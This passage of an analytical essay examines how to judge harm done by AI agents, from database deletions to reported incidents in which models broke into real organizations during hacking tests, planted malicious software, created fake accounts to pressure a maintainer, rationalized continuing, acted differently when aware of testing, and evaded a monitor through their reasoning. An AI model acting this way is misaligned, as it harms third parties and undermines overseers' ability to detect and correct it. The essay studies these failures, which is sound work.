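Among the 72 incidents that caused harm in actual use, however, the most common cause was "wrong target", with 23 incidents, and the most common harm was data loss, with 32. No attacker was involved in 62 of them, and only 2 involved planted instructions. By contrast, 88 of the 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated on commercial products involved an adversary, so research demonstrations give a poor idea of how agents have caused harm so far. The exact counts are uncertain because language models assigned the causes. When another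 model relabeled the 72 incidents without seeing the original labels, it chose the same root cause for 55.

Wang and colleagues also made 108 simulations from 96 of the incidents, most with a control version that lacked only the suspected hazard. Five current models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard, and in at most 1% without it. Differences between the simulated situations explained 75% of the variation in harm, and differences between the models only 2%. This is good evidence that the environment contributes a great deal to harm, but the models' share would have been larger if the team had included much weaker models.

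Warnings helped when they were specific. In simulations that a model had mostly failed before, the researchers added a note after every tool result stating the hazard and its consequence, such as the tests wiping the live database. With these notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 1 of 40 sessions. With an irrelevant note of the same length, the five models still caused harm in 83% to 98% of sessions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash often had information about the hazard and went ahead anyway, so missing information doesn't explain every case.

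*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) separates realized harm, where a real party suffered a consequence, from demonstrated capability, where a researcher showed that harm was possible. In 336 of its 487 records, a generative AI system took the harmful action itself, and 81 of those 336 (24%) involved realized harm.

The 24% figure mostly reflects what people choose to publish. Across the whole registry, 285 records are security disclosures or research demonstrations, and only 5 of them involve realized harm. Another 202 records are accidents or attacks in actual use, and 179 of those involve realized harm. Leaving out the ten websites that supplied the most records raises the figure to 40%, even though the agents are no more dangerous.

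"Realized" is also a yes-or-no label. Kumar and colleagues give the Replit deletion as their example of real data loss, even though Lemkin recovered the data. The label is reasonable, since he lost the data for a while, but it puts a temporary loss in the same category as a permanent one. The registry has too little information on reversibility or financial loss to tell them apart.

### False premises in failed runs

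Public accounts of a deletion seldom include everything the agent read and did beforehand. Benchmarks keep complete records, which researchers can use to find the step where a run went wrong. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,184 failed runs by seven models in three harnesses on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for the runs, and two people then checked each run and settled any disagreements.

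For each run, they identified the "decisive error" that determined the failure. In 30.7% of the runs, this error was a false premise, meaning the agent had acted on an unverified assumption about the task or the environment. This was the most common of nine categories, ahead of gaps in knowledge, at 24.0%.

In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, it tried to move into the repository's folder, but the command failed without printing an error and GPT-5 assumed it had worked. It spent the next 20 steps building the site in the wrong place and discovered the mistake at step 23, when it tried to save the work to the repository. At PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, the command also worked as designed, but in a different environment from the one the agent apparently intended.

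Decisive errors usually came early, at step 7 in the median run, but the first visible sign of trouble typically came around step 16. A person who intervenes only when something looks wrong may be too late, especially if the agent has deleted data in between.

The study covers failed tasks, and most of these failures harmed nobody. It tested older models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and the annotators knew that the runs had failed when they looked for the decisive error. The 30.7% is also not the rate at which acting on a false premise leads to failure. Agents made at least one error in 71% of the successful runs too, but recovered from it.

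### Why public reports can't give a rate of harm

People deciding whether to use an agent would like to know how often it destroys something. Suppose that people use agents N times, that a fraction h of those uses causes serious data loss, and that a fraction q of the losses becomes public. The number of public reports is then

R = N × h × q

Catalogs give only R, the number of reported losses. ROGUE-AI lists 32 data-loss incidents. If those came from 10 million uses and 1% of losses became public, h, the rate of loss per use, would be about 3 in 10,000. If they came from a billion uses and 10% of losses became public, h would be about 3 in 10 million, which is 1,000 times lower. These usage and reporting figures are invented, but nothing in the catalog rules out either pair.

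Trends in the number of reported incidents have the same problem. ROGUE-AI contains 63 incidents first reported in 2025 and 136 first reported in the first ten months of 2026. Agents may have become more dangerous, but more people were also using them, and journalists had learned that deleted databases were newsworthy. Kumar and colleagues add that safeguards that work seldom make the news. They warn against using their registry to estimate failure rates or rank vendors.

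Laboratory tests have a known number of runs, but researchers choose the conditions. *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) gave agents simple jobs and simulated harmless obstacles, such as a missing file or a web page that wouldn't load. In 64.9% of 2,000 runs, the agent took at least one moderately or severely unsafe action, such as bypassing access controls or searching through unrelated private files. In half of these cases, it didn't report the unsafe behavior to the user. The credential mismatch at PocketOS was an obstacle of this kind. But the 64.9% applies to runs in which something had already gone wrong, most of the unsafe actions destroyed nothing, and a language model did the grading. To estimate a rate of data loss from this figure, we would also need to know how often agents meet such obstacles at work and how often they respond by deleting something that matters.

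The coding sessions that Tang and colleagues studied come closer to giving a rate, with 11 episodes of hard-to-reverse damage in 20,574 sessions, or about one in every 1,900. This is still a rough estimate because it counts only damage that developers objected to, and other developers may supervise their agents more or less closely.

Companies that sell agents could do better, since they can count sessions. Cloud providers could count deletions and requests to restore data, but they may not know which deletions came from agents. When the PocketOS agent sent its request with a valid token, Railway's system treated it like a request from any other program.

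## Mistaken beliefs, recklessness and luck

The agents at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club apparently deleted live data because they were wrong about what they were deleting. Whether such a mistake excuses an agent depends on how the agent came to make it, which nobody can tell from the state of the database afterwards.

Four hypothetical agents each run the same deletion after a user asks for a cleanup of old test data. The misled agent checked what the data was, but the data was real and had been mislabeled in the records. The careless agent assumed it had found the test data and never checked. The knowing agent knew the data was real and deleted it anyway. The lucky agent also believed the data was real, but it was test data.

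The first three agents make the same change to the world. The fourth does no harm at all.

### Four verdicts on one deletion

An evaluator can judge these agents by what the deletion did, what the agent intended, what effect was likely given the agent's evidence, or how the agent's policy would perform over many cases.

| Agent | Actual effect | Intention | Expected effect | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
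| Misled | Bad | Good | Good | Good |
| Careless | Bad | Good | Bad | Bad |
| Knowing | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Lucky | Harmless | Bad | Bad, if the evidence supported its belief | Bad |

Judging by the actual effect suits the company that owned the data, which lost the same records in the first three cases and needs them back whether or not the agent checked. An evaluator can also establish the loss without deciding what a language model believes. But this standard penalizes the misled agent, even though it did what a careful operator would have done, and does not penalize the lucky one.

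Intention matters because it predicts how an agent responds to correction. The careless agent stops when the user tells it that the data is real, while the knowing agent carries on because it already knew. A developer repairing an agent needs to know which kind it is. But an agent can mean well and still be dangerous, and judging by intention gives no grounds for faulting the careless agent. By Christiano's definition, and probably by Hubinger's definition of intent alignment, it may even count as aligned.

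An evidence-relative judgment of an act is based on the effects that could be expected given the evidence available to the agent, not on what happened. The philosopher Frank Jackson gave the best-known argument for judging acts this way in 1991. Jill, a doctor, has a patient with a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will probably relieve it without curing it completely. Of drugs B and C, one will cure the patient and the other will kill him, and Jill can't find out which is which. She should obviously prescribe drug A, yet she knows it isn't the best drug, since one of the other two would cure him. If the right act were always the one with the best actual effects, Jill would know that prescribing drug A was wrong.

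The last option treats the deletion as one sample of the agent's policy, which is what the agent does across a range of situations. A company that will run the agent ten thousand times has good reason to ask about the policy, because luck tends to average out. But somebody has to choose the range of situations, and if it includes only test data, never checking before deleting is an excellent policy.

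### What a check is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how much the careless agent's omission matters. Deleting the data has a value of 5 if it is test data and −10,000 if it is real. There is a 2% chance that it is real. Checking reduces the total value by 2 and, for now, always gives the right answer.

Delete at once: 0.98 × 5 − 0.02 × 10,000 = −195.1

Check first: 0.98 × 5 − 2 = 2.9

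Leaving the data alone is worth 0, so the careless agent chose by far the worst of the three options. But 98% of unchecked deletions turn out well, and in those cases the careless agent gets 5 while an agent that checks gets 3. When the data is real, the best result comes from leaving it alone without checking. Checking is therefore never the best choice in hindsight, just as drug A is never the best drug.

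An evaluator who compares the two agents by their actual results will prefer the careless one in 98 cases out of 100. Repeated tests help, but slowly. After 34 unchecked deletions, the chance of having seen no disasters is still 0.98³⁴, or about one half.

With these stakes, checking is worthwhile whenever the chance of real data is above 1 in 5,000, so the case for it doesn't depend on the 2%. An agent that is 99.9% sure it is in a test environment should still check.

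Real checks can also be wrong. If this one mistakes real data for test data 1% of the time, the value of checking first falls from 2.9 to 0.9, and the agent destroys real data about once in 5,000 runs. The misled agent was in one of those rare runs. It cost the company as much as the careless agent did, but its policy is still worth following at that error rate. At an error rate of 1.5%, the policy loses money on average, so a careful agent also has to consider how reliable the check is.

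### Moral luck

Thomas Nagel discussed the human version of this problem in his 1970s essay "Moral Luck". A truck driver has neglected to have the brakes checked. If a child runs into the road and the driver can't stop in time, the driver is to blame for a death. If no child appears, the driver has only been a little careless. Most people think we should blame people only for what they control, and the driver controls the state of the brakes but not whether a child runs into the road. Nagel didn't think this conflict had a satisfactory solution.

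Michael Zimmerman proposed an answer to the problem of moral luck that works well for AI agents. If two drivers are equally careless and only one hits someone, they are equally blameworthy, but the unlucky one is to blame for more things. Likewise, an agent that skips a check and destroys a database is no worse an agent than one that skips the same check and does no damage, although its owner has more to repair.

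Nagel also described luck in a person's circumstances. Someone who lived quietly in Argentina might have become an officer in a concentration camp if he hadn't left Germany on business in 1930. We can't rerun his life to find out, but an evaluator can do something close to this with an AI model by replaying a run many times. If most of the replays end in harm, the original run avoided harm by luck.

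### Models that took real systems for simulated ones

Claude models broke into the systems of three organizations while taking hacking tests, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026). In these tests, the model has to find secret information on another machine in a fictional scenario. According to the prompt, the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left access open. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 runs, and at least two of the organizations hadn't noticed anything.

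Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't get what it needed from its fictional target, so it found a real company with nearly the same name and copied data from that company's systems. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public registry, where 15 outside systems installed it, and used what it obtained from one of them to enter a security company's systems. An internal research model lost contact with its target, looked for another, and broke into an unrelated company's application, but stopped when it recognized that the company was real.

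In July, Anthropic considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It reasoned that the prompt contained false information, so the models had arguably been reasonable to think that what they found was a simulation. The newest model had also stopped on its own. Anthropic was in effect treating its models much like an agent that had been misled.

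A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) added two alignment failures to the operational one. The models may have interpreted evidence to preserve their belief that they were in a simulation, and they were willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In September, after a fuller investigation, Anthropic called these failures biased reasoning and recklessness. It also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements about them.

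New damage doesn't explain the change. The September account adds that Opus 4.7 had modified user records and deleted an account, and it reports a fourth incident. But Anthropic was most worried about Mythos 5, and most of what it knew about that model's effects was already in the July report. If anything, those effects now looked milder, because the company now believed that all 15 systems belonged to security firms that install new software to inspect it.

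Anthropic's verdict on the fourth incident also depended little on effects. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered a third party's machine, changed its settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic was less concerned about this than about the other three incidents, largely because the model had accidentally made its task impossible and had tried to give up eight times. A fault in the test software had kept it from ending the run.

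### Rerunning the transcripts

Anthropic's team wanted to know whether Mythos 5 could have recognized its situation. They showed separate copies of the model each result the original run had received, one at a time, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. In the original run, the model's written reasoning had clearly made that judgment only three times, in about 1% of its actions.

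The comparison probably exaggerates the bias, because the copies saw each result without the preceding context. They hadn't read the statement that there was no internet access, which gave the model a legitimate reason to expect a simulation at first. But the statement was a poor reason to keep expecting one for more than 1,800 actions without systematically testing whether the internet was real.

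The team then reran the transcripts from chosen points with altered evidence. For Mythos 5, they added signs that the system was real, such as genuine certificate information, just before the model committed to its plan. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but its behavior didn't clearly change. The table gives the results for all three models.

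| Model | Change to the transcript | Reruns in which the model carried on |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | None | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the system is real | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A line stating outright that the host is on the public internet | 0% by the original route |
| Opus 4.7 | None | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A registration record for a long-standing business | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the site forbidding access | 23%, mostly just reading |
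| Opus 4.7 | A message from the operator forbidding access | 0% |
| Internal research model | None | 94.5% |
| Internal research model | A fictitious name in place of the real company's | 100% |
| Internal research model | An opening to its reasoning stating that the target is real | 0% |

The models made different mistakes. Mythos 5 resembles the careless agent, although it had seen far more evidence than an agent that never looks. Opus 4.7 was right that the company was real but wrong about the authorization set. In answers to follow-up questions, it called the company real 89% of the time and said that it had authorization 75% of the time. It had hardly examined its belief about authorization. Only 1.5% of reruns contained any reasoning about who owned the system or who had given permission.

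The internal research model had at least run extensive tests, but it misread the results. It classed 31% of them as signs of a real system, while a separate copy that was shown the results one at a time classed 66% that way. In 75% of reruns of this testing period, the model concluded that the internet was a simulation. A model that checks but then favors the convenient answer is somewhere between the misled agent and the careless one.

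In July, Anthropic had been somewhat encouraged by this model's decision to stop. But when the team restarted the transcript at that point and let the model take up to ten more actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of reruns, so the original run may have been lucky. Anthropic fairly notes that a small chance of stopping at each point can add up. If each stretch of ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance, the model would have stopped within 100 actions 43% of the time, but if the chances aren't independent, it might have carried on indefinitely.

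A weakness of these reruns is that they begin partway through a transcript that already contains harmful actions, so some of what follows may be the model continuing a pattern. Anthropic found such a momentum effect in Mythos 5. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when a user message limiting the task's scope was the last thing it read, but in 40% when the same message came three turns earlier.

### Questions and model internals

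The team also interrupted the Mythos 5 transcript at many points to ask whether the model's actions might affect real systems. The model acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers shortly after it settled on its plan, but almost never by the time it published the malicious software. It acknowledged possible harm about twice as often (27% compared with 13%) when the question came as a private note that no operator would read.

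In one exchange, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When the questioner asked why it was going ahead, it lowered the figure to "1 to 2%" or less and pointed out that its next step, registering a throwaway account, wasn't itself harmful. But the account was part of a plan that would do serious harm if the target was real, and 1% is a large chance of serious harm. With the stakes of the invented deletion, acting without a check at 1% has an expected value of about −95. So Mythos 5 looks reckless even by its own estimate.

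Finally, Anthropic examined the models' internal activity. One of its tools translates this activity into short English descriptions. Of 234 actions in which Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated, 44 came with a description indicating that the environment was real. Other descriptions suggested that the model was constructing a justification for continuing. However, the tool's descriptions can be made up, and a model writing an argument for continuing will produce such a description whether or not the argument is sincere. Anthropic treats these results as weak evidence. They add little to the reruns, which are enough to support the charge of recklessness without any claim about the model's hidden beliefs.

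### The replication

Anthropic built simulated hacking tests to see whether the behavior was typical. In these tests, the only solution lay outside the permitted systems. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted malicious code, deceived a person or broke into a third party's systems. Out of 150 runs, Mythos 5 did at least one of these things in 82%, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate of the eight models compared, at 12%.

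None of these runs harmed anybody, so an evaluator looking only at actual effects would pass all of them. The rates are useful evidence about policy, though Anthropic warns against taking them at face value. An automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behavior, and nobody knows how often impossible tasks and unclear permissions occur together in real work. In every run counted as harmful, the model had also correctly written that something about the situation was fake.

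A correct belief doesn't excuse the models completely, because they reached a similar belief in the real incidents and were wrong. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which calls it "prudent to behave as if the consequences may be real". As in the checking calculation, the reasoning is that a model loses little by behaving carefully in a simulation compared with the harm it does by behaving badly in the real world.

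The newer models' lower rates could be misleading in the opposite direction, since a model may behave better when it recognizes that its conduct is being tested. According to cheema, Anthropic found that awareness of being in a test had shaped the model's choices in 32% of audit transcripts for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. The company gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behavior.

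A developer who judges a policy at least learns what to repair. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic trained one version with exercises that reward a model for accepting failure when something legitimately blocks its task. It released another version, trained without the exercises, that its employees found more usable. The company now calls removing them a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained with more of these exercises averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

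Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which made the models. Anthropic has agreed to let METR, an independent evaluator, investigate all four incidents with access to transcripts and staff. That investigation is separate from METR's October review of part of Anthropic's August risk report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The review relied solely on the risk report, so it doesn't test the reassessment. Independent evidence about Mythos 5 comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body that had an incident of its own.

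### Near misses and blocked attempts

In July 2026, UK AISI found that agents had acted against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking challenge. The testers had deliberately given the models internet access. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The developer refused the code, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) concludes that no real-world harm resulted, but calls the incident serious.

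Judging by effects can still work here, because failed attempts usually change something. The fake accounts existed, and a real person had to deal with a malicious submission. Nobody had authorized these changes, so they count against the agent under a permission standard even though the attack failed. A command that a database rejects is a harder case, since it may leave only a line in a log.

In such cases, an evaluator can ask what effect was to be expected. Mythos 5 had no good reason to think that the developer would refuse the code, and had tried to make refusal less likely. The expected harm was therefore high, whatever the developer then did. Nagel made a similar point about attempted murder. The law punishes it less severely than murder, although the only difference may be that the victim was wearing a bulletproof vest or that a bird flew into the path of the bullet.

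Suppose a permission system stops 99% of deletions of real data. Deleting without a check is then worth 4.9 − 2 = 2.9, the same as checking first. An agent that knows about this safeguard could reasonably rely on it, much as a programmer relies on a test suite. If the agent doesn't know about it, deleting without a check is still reckless given its evidence. The two agents are equally safe for the company only while the safeguard is in place.

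Evaluators should therefore find out why an attempt failed or never took place. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges in which a supply-chain attack on an outside party was a tempting shortcut. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, Opus 5 in 1%, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 in none.

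The two perfect scores don't mean the same thing. Opus 5.5's reasoning for not attacking was mostly that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5's was mostly that there were practical obstacles, which suggests that it might attack if attacking were easier. A record of effects can't distinguish the two models, but a test without those obstacles could. Even then, the result for Opus 5.5 would be hard to interpret, because Järviniemi and colleagues found that the newer Anthropic models often suspected that their alignment was being tested.

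The choice of situations also affects the verdict on Mythos 5. It attacked in 60% of these simulated runs and did serious harm in 82% of Anthropic's. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs (21%) of the original challenge. These figures measure somewhat different behavior, but all are estimates of how readily the model oversteps, and none is its rate in ordinary use.

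An agent's explanations can help or hinder an evaluator who wants to catch such attempts. When Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the July transcripts, the monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. Without the reasoning, when it saw only instructions, actions and results, it flagged about 50%. But the monitor would probably have missed the internal research model's incident if that model hadn't mentioned the harm in its reasoning, because the harm was hard to recognize from the actions alone.

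### Does judging expected effects bring intention back in?

Evaluators can consider an agent's evidence, which is different from its intentions and beliefs. Even if nobody can establish what Mythos 5 believed when it published the malicious software, an evaluator can list everything the model had read beforehand and determine what a careful reader would have concluded.

The model's beliefs are especially hard to establish here because its actions did not match its answers. Järviniemi and colleagues replaced the summary that Mythos 5 carried forward from its earlier work with edited versions, each containing more evidence that the developer was a real person outside the exercise. With enough edits, the model mostly said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When the researchers instead let it continue the task, it attacked in every sample, even with 16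 edits. After they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Five of the six other models tested also often attacked in circumstances where they said an attack would cause real harm.

Axios reported in *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) that in August, UK AISI was still unsure when the agent had understood that its actions were real. There may have been no single belief behind both the agent's answers and its attacks. Anthropic says that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. An evidence-relative judgment, which assesses the agent's actions against the evidence it had, doesn't require settling these questions.

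Judging an agent by the evidence available to it requires a rule about which evidence counts as available. If only what the agent has read counts, an agent can avoid blame by not looking. The careless agent could then say that nothing it had read pointed to real data. An evaluator can deal with this by judging the decision not to look as a separate act. In the invented example, the careless agent saved 2 and accepted an expected loss of 200, and it could have known this before it looked at anything.

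An agent's actions are still judged by their effects, but its intentions help predict what those effects will be. Registering an email address normally harms nobody, but Mythos 5 wanted one to publish malicious software, and the expected effects of registering it depended on that plan. An evaluator who ignored the plan would have found nothing wrong until much later.

The lucky agent shows a limit of judging agents by their effects, whether actual or expected. Suppose that everything it had read pointed clearly to test data, and that it believed the data was real only because it had misread a file name. Given its evidence, the deletion had an expected value close to 5, and it did turn out well. Yet the agent was willing to destroy a company's records. Rerunning it on a copy of real data would probably reveal this, which is a reason to judge policies as well as single acts. But if its owner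 retires the agent that evening, it will never handle real data, and its willingness will never cause harm. Anyone who still thinks that it acted badly must be judging it by its intention.
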